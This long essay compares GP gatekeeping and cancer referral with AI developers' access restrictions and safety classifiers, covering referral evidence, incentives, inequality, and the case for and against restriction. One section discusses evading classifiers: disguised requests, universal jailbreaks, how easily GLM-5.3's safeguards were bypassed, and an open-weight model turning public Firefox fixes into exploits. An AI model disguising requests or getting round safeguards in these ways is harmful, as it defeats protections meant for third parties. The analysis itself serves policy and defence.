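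| Patients | Spending under gatekeeping |
|---|---|
| Privately insured Americans | $1,835 a year, compared with $1,959 without a gatekeeper |
| Patients in Bavaria | €9.65 less per patient |
| American children who switched to a gatekeeping plan | Fell from $486 to $180 |
| American adults in a gatekeeping plan | 29% higher in total |
| Americans in a gatekeeping plan, payments to doctors only | 4% higher |

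One reason for the disagreement is that the people who choose gatekeeping plans differ from those who choose other plans. In one American study, children in gatekeeping plans cost more than other children, but the researchers estimated that they would have cost 4% less if the two groups had been alike. Patients with gatekeepers also see their GPs more often, which offsets some of the savings on specialists. Greenfield and colleagues compared countries with and without gatekeeping and found no significant difference in the share of national income they spend on health.

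Patients tend to prefer direct access. In a 1997 survey, American primary care doctors thought gatekeeping controlled costs and helped with preventive care but made the use of hospitals, tests and specialists less appropriate.

Few of the studies measured whether patients lived longer or felt better, which is harder than counting visits and bills. An AI developer would have the same difficulty, because it could count the requests that reach a restricted model but not how many attacks the restriction prevented.

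### The cancer argument

In 2011, two Danish researchers suggested that gatekeeping might lead to more deaths. They were trying to explain why patients in Denmark and Britain, which both had strong gatekeeping, were less likely to survive cancer than patients elsewhere in Europe, although treatment seemed comparable.

The researchers compared one-year survival among cancer patients diagnosed between 1995 and 1999 in 19 European countries, adjusting for deaths from other causes. One-year survival is a reasonable guide to early diagnosis, because patients diagnosed late often die within months. Survival was significantly lower in countries with gatekeepers, by roughly five to seven percentage points.

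They offered several explanations. Gatekeeping had allowed governments to tolerate long waiting lists, since patients could keep seeing their GP in the meantime. A GP who knew the list was long might hesitate to add to it, especially if hospital doctors looked down on those who referred too many people. Some GPs could not order scans and had to refer patients to a specialist who could. Patients might also put off an appointment because they did not want to bother a doctor they knew and liked.

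These explanations are all plausible, but a comparison between countries cannot confirm them. Countries with gatekeepers also differ from others in wealth, smoking, hospital equipment and how thoroughly they record cancers. The researchers adjusted for two measures of cancer-record quality, but not for the other differences. They also found lower survival where patients registered with a particular GP and where the GP was usually the first doctor they saw. The same countries tend to have all three arrangements, so the data cannot show which of them matters, if any does. The 19 "countries" also included England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland separately, although their health services are similar.

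Later evidence is mixed. *How health system factors affect primary care practitioners’ decisions to refer patients* cites a European study that found no link between a higher probability of seeing a GP first and lower survival. The study also found no uniform model of gatekeeping in Europe, so sorting countries into those with and without gatekeepers hides a lot of variation.

Researchers have also tested whether GPs in countries with low cancer survival are slower to act. *GP cancer referral delays may explain UK's low cancer survival rates* (O'Dowd, 2015) reported a study suggesting that they are. British GPs' representatives replied that GPs were getting better at spotting possible cancer but needed more resources. *General practitioners' clinical decision-making in patients that could have cancer* found the opposite in another part of Europe. It gave 427 GPs descriptions of patients whose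 cancer risk was 1.2% to 3.6%. GPs in the Baltic states, where cancer survival is lower, were more likely to order a key test or refer the patient than GPs in four Nordic countries. A GP's prompt decision does little good if the patient then waits months for a scan or cannot get effective treatment.

Direct access also causes delays, because patients have to work out which specialist they need. *Diagnostic process of cancer in a health system without gatekeeping* concludes from a survey of patients at one hospital that diagnosis is no better without a gatekeeper. But the researchers surveyed whichever patients were convenient to reach and relied on their memories of events before diagnosis, so it is weak evidence for either side.

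The Danish paper *A differentiated approach to referrals from general practice* suggests that GPs who were good gatekeepers had become too reluctant to refer, and that slow access to tests made the delay worse. It did not recommend abolishing gatekeeping, and Denmark and England both kept it while introducing urgent referral routes for suspected cancer. The share of English cancer patients diagnosed as an emergency fell from one in four to one in five in the five years to 2019, according to the response to Sripa and colleagues' review in MDDUS's *GP "gatekeeping" offers mixed benefits*.

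### Reluctant practices and mortality

Comparing practices within one country removes many of the differences between countries. *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality* followed 215,284 patients from 8,049 English practices for up to four years after a cancer diagnosis in 2009. It divided the patients into three groups by how often their practice made urgent referrals and what share of its cancers were found through those referrals.

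| Practice's use of urgent referral | Share of patients | Death rate compared with the middle group | Estimated share who died within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 4% lower | 47% |
| Intermediate | 47% | – | 49% |
| Low | 37% | 7% higher | 52% |

If referral caused the whole difference, about 2,400 more patients from the low-use practices would have been alive after four years had those practices referred patients as the middle group did. The pattern held for each of the main cancers except breast cancer, perhaps because screening finds many breast tumours before a GP has to decide whether to refer.

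Part of the difference may be due to lead-time bias, in which earlier diagnosis makes survival look longer without delaying death. Suppose a tumour will kill a patient in December whatever doctors do. If they find it in March, the patient survives for nine months after diagnosis, and if they find it in June, for six. The researchers could not correct for this bias, but they thought it too small to explain the whole result. When England introduced urgent referral guidelines in 2005, the time to diagnosis fell by only 5.4 days on average.

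A larger study of 1.47 million cancers diagnosed between 2011 and 2015 used five years of referral data for each practice, which reduced the effect of chance. It compared the fifth of patients whose practices made urgent referrals most often with the fifth whose practices made them least often. After adjusting for practice size and patients' age and sex, the first group's practices referred about twice as many people, and their cancer patients had a 4% lower death rate. Death rates were 5% lower for bowel and lung cancer, 4% lower for breast cancer and 12% lower for prostate cancer.

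In this study, patients from high-referring practices were also less likely to have advanced cancer at diagnosis, except for those with bowel cancer. Earlier diagnosis seemed to account for about half of the overall reduction in deaths. But a third of the patients had no recorded cancer stage, and the large effect for prostate cancer may partly reflect tests that find slow-growing tumours. Patients with these tumours live a long time even without treatment, so diagnosing more of them lowers the average death rate.

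Both studies suggest that patients do modestly better when GPs refer more readily, although practices that refer readily may also be better in other ways. Neither study compared gatekeeping with direct access, because every practice was part of the same gatekeeping system. The findings fit the Danish team's view that the danger comes from reluctant GPs and slow tests, and they support NICE's decision to lower the referral threshold to 3%.

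### Paying the gatekeeper

A GP advises the patient but also rations care on behalf of whoever pays for it. *The Effects of Budgets on Doctors Behaviour* (Dusheiko, Gravelle and colleagues, 2003) describes payment as a way to balance the two roles. A doctor who is free to spend other people's money has reason to refer generously, since an unnecessary referral does the doctor little harm but a missed illness can ruin the doctor's reputation.

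The most common restraint is capitation, a fixed sum for each registered patient, sometimes adjusted for how ill the patient is likely to be. If the sum has to cover hospital care, the doctor loses money with each referral, but if it covers only the doctor's own work, the doctor can save time by referring patients. Patients in American health plans that paid primary care doctors by capitation were more likely to be referred for problems where referral was discretionary than patients in plans without gatekeepers.

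England tried a stronger incentive in 1991. Larger practices could volunteer to become "fundholders" and receive a budget to buy certain planned operations for their patients. They could keep any money left over, but had to spend it on services for patients. This could include improving their premises, which the GPs might later sell at a profit. By 1997, more than half the population was registered with a fundholding practice.

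Dusheiko and colleagues explain the incentive by the price each practice faced. If an operation cost £1,000, a fundholder paid the full amount from its own budget. For other practices, the local health authority paid, and if about 100 practices shared the consequences equally, each operation cost the GP's own practice only about £10.

Fundholders sent fewer patients for surgery, but the practices that volunteered were different from the start. To separate the effect of the incentive from those existing differences, the researchers compared how admissions changed at former fundholders and at other practices after a new government abolished the scheme in April 1999. They used data on more than 7,000 practices for the two years before and the two years after. Any national trend would have affected both groups, so the difference between the two changes is an estimate of the incentive's effect.

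In the published version, *The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors* (2006), abolishing fundholding raised former fundholders' admissions for the operations they had paid for by 3.5% to 5.1%, and by around 8% for the practices that had joined the scheme first. In the 2003 version, the incentive explained 57% of the gap between fundholders and other practices, and existing differences between them explained the rest. Emergency admissions, which were not part of the budget, did not change.

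These results show that money had a small influence on GPs' decisions where they had discretion. They do not show whether the patients who missed out on surgery needed it. Fundholders' patients may also have had shorter waits than other patients, and complaints about unequal treatment were one reason for ending the scheme.

Fundholders also found a way to enlarge their budgets. Health authorities set each budget according to how many operations the practice's patients had in the year before it joined. In a study of 58 practices, those about to join raised their admissions that year and cut them once they had the money. A target for reducing an AI company's false positives would encourage similar behavior if regulators measured progress from the company's own starting point, since a company that began with an unnecessarily strict classifier could easily show a large improvement.

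### The American backlash

Many American patients and doctors disliked the gatekeeping that insurers introduced in the 1980s and early 1990s. When the insurer United Healthcare gave its members direct access to specialists in 1994, experts expected the rest of the industry to follow, but most insurers did not, according to Business Insurance's *HMOs still using gatekeeper model* (2000). Many of them kept gatekeeping and steered members to a different insurance product if they wanted direct access.

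Researchers studied what happened when Harvard Vanguard, a large medical group in Massachusetts, ended gatekeeping. California Healthline's *Study Examines Managed Care 'Gatekeeping'* reported in 2001 that first visits to specialists rose slightly, most of all among patients with back pain. Stephen Pearson, one of the researchers, concluded that this kind of system could offer open access "without breaking the bank". The team warned that other health plans might get different results.

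Another study compared two plans from the same insurer in the Midwest, one with gatekeepers and one that let members go directly to specialists. PsychiatryOnline's *Gatekeepers Aren’t Money Savers, RAND Study Concludes* (2002) reported that removing gatekeepers might not raise costs. Total spending in the study was 29% higher under gatekeeping.

The Harvard Vanguard result is reassuring for medicine because most people do not want to see a specialist about a problem their own doctor can treat. The developer of a restricted AI model could not be reassured in the same way, because even if opening the model to everyone raised use by only 2%, the increase might include the few people the restriction was meant to keep out.

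### Who gets referred less

A gatekeeper can in principle make care fairer by giving specialists' time to those who need it most, rather than those who ask most insistently, but some groups get fewer referrals than others. Wynne and Ashworth (2025), in *Inequalities in cancer 2-week-wait referrals*, studied urgent cancer referrals from 6,307 English practices in 2021–22. After adjusting for age, illness and many other differences, they found that practices with more Asian patients, Black patients or smokers made fewer referrals.

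The average practice made 4,307 urgent referrals per 100,000 patients. Each additional percentage point of Black patients was associated with about 14 fewer referrals, and each additional percentage point of Asian patients with about seven fewer. Black patients made up 0.3% of the list at practices near the bottom of the range and 12.7% at those near the top, a gap that corresponds to about 180 fewer referrals, or 4% of the average. The same calculation for smokers gives about 535 fewer referrals, or 12%, even though smoking raises the risk of many cancers.

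Some of the ethnic difference may be justified, because it was largest for skin cancer, which is much less common in people with dark skin. But Asian and Black patients in the UK are more likely to be diagnosed when their cancer is already advanced, which suggests that some are referred too late. Poverty made a difference only for lung cancer. Because the data describe whole GP practices, they cannot show whether GPs treated individual patients differently or some patients came to the GP less often.

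Records of individual patients show similar gaps for less urgent problems. Among children and young people with back pain, GPs referred 31% of those from the least deprived areas and 25% of those from the most deprived, according to *Sociodemographic disparities in primary care management of back pain in children*. Those from deprived areas were more likely to get a painkiller prescription. Minority ethnic groups had fewer referrals.

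*Social inequalities in patient experiences with general practice* cites earlier research that found greater inequalities in referral for less critical conditions and where doctors had no explicit guidance. A GP has a rule to follow when a patient is coughing up blood, but referral for a sore knee depends more on how well the patient argues and how much the doctor sympathises.

Inequality can also arise at points other than referral. In Kirkwood and Pollock (2025), *Outsourcing National Health Service Surgery to the Private Sector*, private hospitals that treated NHS patients had half the NHS's waiting times for hip and knee replacements, and the poorest fifth of patients waited longer than the richest fifth. *Inequalities in Access to Specialist Allergy Services in the United Kingdom* found that the most affluent patients in a national register were three times as likely as the most deprived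 to get NHS immunotherapy, a treatment that trains the body to tolerate an allergen. Access to a drug for chronic hives, however, was evenly spread.

People with money can also bypass the gatekeeper. Jessica Brady, whose death led to Jess's Rule, eventually got her diagnosis from a private specialist. In the US, *Will disease management spell the end for primary care gatekeepers* reported that members of plans that allowed care outside the approved network spent 20% of claims money on it. This relieves pressure on the gatekeeper, but it also leaves the people best placed to complain about bad gatekeeping with the least need to do so.

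### When the seller is the gatekeeper

An AI developer has a stronger conflict of interest than a fundholding GP, because it sells the models it restricts and judges whether its own decisions were mistaken. Fundholders could not pay themselves the money they saved, and hospitals and a national cancer register recorded what happened to their patients. When a developer reports fewer false positives, outsiders usually cannot check what it counted as one.

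A developer has incentives both to loosen access and to tighten it. Approving a doubtful but wealthy customer brings in revenue, while any misuse would harm other people. But an attack that used its restricted model would cause a scandal, and refusing a small customer costs it almost nothing.

Small customers could therefore lose out even if nobody intended it. Suppose it costs $300 in staff time to check an applicant properly. A security company that spends $200,000 a year on the model would cover that cost, but an independent researcher who spends $240 a year would not. A developer that considers only its profits will check the company and ignore the researcher, however honest both are.

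Governments influence the decision too. In June 2026, US government export controls made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its newest models. The White House also has a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies access to the most advanced models before public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme as poorly understood.

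*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, criticises this way of working. It accepts good reasons for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and how someone denied access can appeal. It calls "trusted partner" a political label rather than a technical level of access. It warns that a developer negotiating alone with a government has little power to refuse it, particularly if giving officials early access helps the company win public contracts. Agreed standards across the industry would give companies a stronger basis for refusing.

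RUSI contrasts American practice with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. The published rules still leave some questions open, because under the EU's code of practice outside evaluators should get "appropriate access", a term the code does not define.

### What the people outside lose

A small laboratory that cannot get access to the restricted model has to do more of the work itself or accept weaker answers. This matters most when its competitors have access. If two laboratories are working on the same vaccine and only the one at a university with a large compliance department gets approval, the other may finish second for reasons unrelated to the quality or safety of its research.

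A developer might also treat an independent researcher's weak credentials as a sign of danger. Suppose 1,000 independent researchers apply, five of whom plan misuse. Refusing all 1,000 stops those five but turns away 995 honest people, or 199 for each dishonest one. That may be justified for a tool that could shut down a power station, but not for help with a well-known software flaw. The developer might do better to ask for a reference or let applicants start with less dangerous tasks.

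The public also loses if gatekeeping excludes researchers who would have found faults in the model. RUSI expects that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to find security problems such as jailbreaks. Some security researchers already say they do not understand what kind of access they have or how much they are allowed to test. An evaluator who sees only the filtered public version cannot tell how dangerous the model would be without the filters.

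People outside the US also risk being cut off overnight by a decision in Washington. A hospital in Lisbon that relied on an American model to check its software would have had no say in the June suspension and could not have appealed to a Portuguese court. RUSI expects such episodes to encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on ones whose weights anyone can download. It mentions a planned British model backed by defence companies, Latam-GPT in Latin America, and a national programme in Singapore that builds on the Chinese model Qwen. If customers switch to systems that don't restrict access, the American developer loses its influence over how they use AI.

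### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons for making these decisions themselves. Before release, they know the most about what a model can do because only they have tested it. They also have to act quickly. RUSI concedes that standards bodies often move more slowly than security policy, so a developer that waited for an international standard might have to withhold its model from everyone for years.

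The head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders also benefits people outside the programme. When one of Anthropic's early partners repairs a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer, including the hospital in Lisbon. This argument is weaker for software that only one country or organisation uses, because the partners may never look at it.

Starting with a small group lets a developer correct mistakes before they affect many people. OpenAI used this reasoning in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to assess its properties and discuss the consequences. Anthropic later expanded Project Glasswing, which shows that an initial restriction can be temporary.

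Choosing large organisations first is also defensible, because many people depend on them and they can keep a dangerous tool secure. A developer has limited staff to check applications, so approving one company that maintains an operating system may protect more people than approving 1,000 individuals. RUSI considers other reasons for tiered access reasonable too, including managing legal liability and giving vetted experts models without the usual safeguards, which the developer could not safely offer to the public.

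A developer cannot publish everything about how it decides who gets access, because impostors could tell what to forge if it announced exactly which credentials would secure approval. It could still publish the general criteria, how long decisions normally take and the grounds for refusal, as NICE publishes the symptoms that justify an urgent referral. The research on inequality suggests that this would help most in borderline cases, where reviewers have the most discretion.

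Developers also have commercial reasons not to exclude people needlessly. Mythos costs no more than Fable, so Anthropic earns no premium by making it scarce, and frustrated customers can go to a competitor. However, competition helps large companies more than independent researchers, because every developer faces the same cost of checking a small customer. A shared verification service could reduce that cost, since researchers would need to prove who they are and what they work on only once. If an independent body ran the service and heard appeals, developers would still set the safety requirements for their own models but would no longer be the only judges of who met them.

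## Deception, shared errors and ways round the gate

The comparison between cancer referral and AI access is weakest for deliberate misuse, because GPs rarely face the problems it creates. Most patients want their GP to find out what is wrong with them, whereas an attacker wants a safety classifier to reach the wrong answer. An attacker can also reuse a weakness once they find it, harm strangers with the result, or avoid the classifier altogether by downloading another model.

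### Why ordinary traffic is a poor test

A developer that tests its classifier on ordinary traffic mostly learns how well it catches people who don't disguise their requests. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 harmful requests, 950 of them blunt and 50 disguised. If the classifier catches 99% of the blunt ones and 40% of the disguised ones, it catches about 96% overall. But about 30 of the 40 requests it misses are disguised, and these probably come from the people who have thought hardest about doing harm.

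The hit rate can also fall while the classifier stays the same. If blocked users learn to disguise their requests, and half of all harmful requests end up disguised, the hit rate will fall to about 70%. The developer may not notice, because the people who label the sample can miss disguised requests too. If they missed all of them, they would report a hit rate of 99%.

### Patients who deceive doctors

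The closest medical case is a patient who invents or exaggerates pain to get a controlled drug, which the law restricts because people misuse or sell it. Opioids such as oxycodone and fentanyl are the main example. No test measures pain objectively, so a doctor cannot prove that a patient is lying. *Diagnosis of Pain Deception Using Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2* cites one estimate that 1.25% to 10.4% of patients with chronic pain are deceiving their doctors, and another of 20% to 40%. In *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain*, 81% of the 48 forensic doctors surveyed thought they had few means of detecting pretence with certainty.

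Doctors rarely notice when researchers deceive them. Researchers sometimes send trained actors, known as standardised patients, to test how doctors handle a complaint. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* found three studies that recorded how often clinicians detected the actor, and the rate was only 3%. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, ten students consulted doctors on Chinese telemedicine platforms about hives or a child's diarrhoea, and no doctor voiced any suspicion. These studies suggest that doctors usually believe a story unless something prompts them to doubt it. However, the students had a week's training and wanted nothing that a doctor would hesitate to give, so the studies don't show how often doctors would catch someone seeking opioids.

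Doctors can become suspicious of a patient just for asking for a drug by name. *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* describes an experiment in which 192 primary care doctors watched videos of patients with back pain. Each doctor saw, at random, a patient who asked for oxycodone or one who just asked for help with the pain. When the patient asked for oxycodone, 21% of doctors listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% when the request was general. But an honest patient may name oxycodone because it worked last time, and a dishonest one may avoid naming it so as not to raise suspicion. A classifier that relies on alarming words has the same weakness, since a nurse who asks bluntly about a lethal dose can look more suspicious than a poisoner who words the question carefully.

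Deception makes medicine's accuracy figures a poor guide to how well an AI service would detect misuse, but it does not rule out referral, because doctors and developers can look for evidence that the person did not supply. In the Spanish survey, 73% of forensic doctors checked patients' stories against test results or medical histories. An AI service can similarly check credentials and earlier requests. The developer should also separately measure how often its classifier catches requests that experts have disguised, and have those experts try new disguises each time it improves the classifier.

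### Pooling prescription records

A doctor who cannot tell whether a patient is lying may still be able to find out whether other doctors have prescribed the same drug. Some patients go "doctor shopping", collecting prescriptions from several doctors who do not know about one another. If each doctor has a one in five chance of believing a false story, someone who visits ten doctors has an 89% chance of getting at least one prescription and will get two on average.

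To make this harder, American states run prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. Doctors can search them before they prescribe. New York started the first in 1918 and closed it in 1921, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, but by 2021 every state had one. *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities* reports that few doctors checked the databases when checks were voluntary. Forty states have since made checks compulsory in at least some circumstances, according to *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events*.

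Sharing records seems to reduce doctor shopping. *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain* describes a randomised trial of 754 patients who had each used at least three prescribers and three pharmacies within three months. The researchers told doctors about their patients' other prescriptions and sent advice on safer prescribing. Over the next year, patients whose doctors received this information had greater reductions than the control group in their number of prescribers (24%), pharmacies (16%) and opioid prescriptions (15%). The trial did not measure overdoses. *Exploring Non-Pharmacological Interventions as Part of Multimodal Management to Prevent Opioid Misuse* cites a study of Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes, which linked record-sharing programmes to 8.9% fewer opioid prescriptions and fewer opioid-related hospital stays.

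It is much less clear that the programmes save lives. Rhodes, Wilson and colleagues reviewed 22 American studies in *The effectiveness of prescription drug monitoring programs at reducing opioid-related harms* (2019). Thirteen looked at overdoses and similar events, and only two of these found a significant overall effect. Overdose deaths fell after a programme began in one study and rose in the other. Two studies of crime and the diversion of drugs to other people found no significant effect.

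Florida shows why the effect of prescription monitoring is hard to measure. *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida* cites a finding that the state's opioid overdose deaths fell by 25% between 2010 and 2012, and that the fall was associated with its monitoring programme. The supply of prescription opioids also fell in Florida, but it fell at the same time in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia, which started their programmes in 2012, 2018 and 2003 respectively. Something other than monitoring may therefore explain much of the change.

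### What happens to people who are refused

Monitoring can harm patients in real pain. *Opioid deprescribing* links monitoring to undertreated pain and strained trust between patients and doctors. *An inevitable wave of prescription drug monitoring programs* adds that some patients may avoid medicine they need because they fear being labelled addicts. Patients also have some reason to fear for their privacy, since information on thousands of patients leaked from Florida's database during a criminal investigation.

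People who depend on opioids still want them after a doctor refuses, and some buy heroin or fentanyl instead. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues, 2022) examines people's own accounts of why they switched. Such accounts can show how a policy pushes someone towards illicit drugs, but not how many people it affects.

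The statistics on this are mixed. *Opioid deprescribing* cites research linking monitoring to more heroin overdoses, but none of the four studies of heroin deaths that Rhodes and colleagues reviewed found a link. Another study in their review covered 22 states and found no overall effect on admissions for heroin treatment, although admissions rose significantly in ten states and fell in three. A rise in admissions could be partly good news, if doctors who checked the database recognised more patients with an addiction and sent them for treatment.

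The Australian state of Victoria made monitoring compulsory around the time new rules restricted opioid subsidies. *Prescription opioid supply‐restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications* reports that opioid-related emergency visits then fell among people with opioid prescriptions, while visits related to other substances rose at first. Among people with at least four opioid prescriptions in six months, neither change differed significantly from the control group's.

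An AI developer that counts refusals will likewise not know how much harm it has prevented, because some of the people it refuses will get help elsewhere. It could reduce this problem by sharing records of misuse with other developers, as doctors share records of prescriptions. But pharmacies can usually identify the person collecting a controlled drug, whereas someone can open an account with another AI company under a different name. Sharing would therefore work best for customers whose identities have been verified.

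It could also do them more harm, since a researcher wrongly suspected by one company might lose access everywhere. The evidence on monitoring supports a cautious version in which developers share only confirmed misuse and people can see and correct their own records. AI records would have one advantage over the American databases, because a developer can record the requests it refused. The databases list only the drugs that pharmacies dispensed, so a patient whom nine doctors have refused can look to the tenth like someone who has never asked.

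### One classifier, one set of mistakes

GPs make thousands of mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones. *Perceptions of stimulant and buprenorphine diversion and strategies to address it* describes what 21 psychiatrists and primary care doctors said they did when they suspected a patient was passing on a controlled drug. Some did nothing at first, while others demanded more frequent visits, stopped prescribing the drug or dropped the patient. The researchers warn that people could exploit these differences.

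The same variation protects honest people. Suppose 10,000 people take the same harmless request to different reviewers, each of whom has an independent 2% chance of wrongly refusing it. The reviewers refuse about 200 people, but if those 200 each ask a different reviewer, only about four get a second refusal. A single classifier can also wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests, but refuse the same ones every time. If this request is one of them, the classifier refuses all 10,000 people, and asking again in the same words does not help.

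GPs' mistakes are not fully independent either, because GPs have similar training and follow the same guidelines. In Kostopoulou and colleagues' lung cancer study, many GPs missed the same patients, especially those who were short of breath. But a patient can choose a GP who thinks differently, whereas the same classifiers screen every Fable user's requests.

Attackers benefit from this uniformity. A story that fools one doctor may fail with the next, but a jailbreak that works for one user will often work for others until the developer changes the classifier. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock a specific harmful behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a wide range. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant. The severity scale it is drafting with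 other companies asks four questions about a jailbreak:

- How much does it add to what people can already do with other tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily can other people find out about it?

Developers can also correct a shared mistake for everybody at once. When Anthropic retrained its classifier after the June suspension, it blocked the reported technique for all Fable users within three weeks. Its August update let far more harmless biology questions through. By contrast, sending guidelines to GPs has made little or no difference to how many patients they refer.

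But corrections can spread new mistakes just as quickly. The June retraining also produced more false positives in everyday programming. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more of them as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

The comparison with GPs still holds when checks share errors, but shared errors are a reason to add checks that fail in different ways. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful requests, and the service blocks any request that either one flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% of harmful requests get past both. If half of the requests that fool one also fool the other, 2.5% get through, ten times as many. A developer should therefore train the second classifier on different data, and preferably have a different team build it. A second classifier will also block more harmless requests, so users need a way to appeal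 to a person or a differently built system.

### Who bears the harm

If an AI provider fails to spot an attacker, the people harmed have usually never used its service, whereas a missed cancer harms the patient. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this risk with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had published some security fixes before delivering them to users. The model used these fixes to develop attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox's roughly 200 million users could not have protected themselves until the update arrived.

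Medical decisions sometimes harm third parties too. *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking* points out that doctor shopping is not only for personal use, so a doctor who believes a false story may end up supplying opioids to strangers. In this respect, controlled drugs are a better model for dangerous AI requests than cancer referral is.

The difference affects where a developer should set its threshold. Suppose that wrongly blocking a request costs the user $5 in extra work. If the only harm were a $50 loss to the user, the threshold formula would give a cutoff of about 9%. If an attack would cost 100,000 strangers $50 each, the total harm would be $5 million and the cutoff about one in a million.

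It also limits what a developer can learn from research on patients' preferences. A patient may reasonably decide to wait a month rather than have an unpleasant test, because the risk is mostly their own, but a user of an AI system cannot accept the risk of its answer on behalf of the people an attack would hurt.

### Downloading another model

Someone blocked by a classifier may be able to download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 and run it privately, beyond its developer's control. The value of restricting a closed model, whose weights are private, therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. Researchers usually express this gap as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists several of the group's estimates, including one for general ability from May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight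 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the group's October estimate for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives another, made in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index of ability to calculate the gap on 3 December.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
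|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 177 days |

The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka compared it with publicly available closed models, and noted that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

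The cybersecurity estimates matter more for a model like Mythos. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April, scores 165, and the best closed models score 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. AISI found that open-weight models were catching up, after lagging by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch AI's later results do not show whether this has continued.

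Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI, which does not, found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. Open-weight models can also cost less to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

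In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes that this progress has made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. That seems too strong, because a delay of a few months can be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If defenders repaired a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, 73% would be left after three months and 53% after six. But a repair only helps once it reaches users, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing it too early can help attackers.

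An attacker who switches to an open-weight model is in some ways like a patient who turns to a drug dealer. Both have bypassed the gatekeeper, who can no longer see what they do. But while the fentanyl dealers sell is stronger than most prescribed opioids, the best open-weight model is still weaker than the best closed one. Restricting closed models therefore leaves determined attackers with a less capable tool, at least for a time.

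The comparison with GPs fails for any task that an open-weight model can do equally well, because an attacker who has downloaded that model no longer needs the developer, whereas a patient who avoids the GP still needs a surgeon to operate. The developer should stop restricting such tasks. For tasks that only closed models can do, the restriction delays attackers, and the developer should review it whenever a better open-weight model appears.

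Biology may need a different schedule. AISI warns that its cybersecurity results do not support conclusions about other abilities, so a six-month gap in hacking is weak evidence of the gap in designing viruses. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer, so the same delay may give biologists too little time to prepare.

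## Auditing referrals and auditing an AI system

England runs several checks on how well urgent referral works, using its national cancer register and other health records. An AI developer can copy most of these checks, but it will never have a register of the harmful requests it answered.

### Reading the two rates together

England's main national measures of urgent cancer referral are the conversion rate and the detection rate. The 2010 and 2020 figures below come from Smith and colleagues, and the 2023 figures come from NHS England.

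| Year to March | Urgent referrals per 100,000 people | Conversion rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,730 | 10.8% | 42.3% |
| 2020 | 4,219 | 6.6% | 53.5% |
| 2023 | 5,071 | 6.0% | 55.6% |

Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025) still puts the conversion rate at around 6%.

Both rates count the cancers that doctors found through urgent referral, but they divide that number by different totals. It follows that

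detection rate = conversion rate × urgent referrals / cancers treated.

In the year to March 2019, for example, GPs made 2,245,524 urgent referrals, 7.3% of which led to a cancer diagnosis, and hospitals recorded 313,525 cancers. The formula gives a detection rate of 52%. These figures come from *Cancer detection via primary care urgent referral and association with practice characteristics*, which excludes the most common skin cancers and reports a detection rate of 41% for the year to March 2010.

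Health services have to read the two rates together because either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. A practice that referred only patients with an obvious tumour would have a very high conversion rate, and one that referred everybody would have a perfect detection rate.

| Conversion rate | Detection rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | GPs refer more readily |
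| Rises | Falls | GPs have become more reluctant |
| Rises | Rises | GPs have got better at choosing whom to refer, or have better tests |
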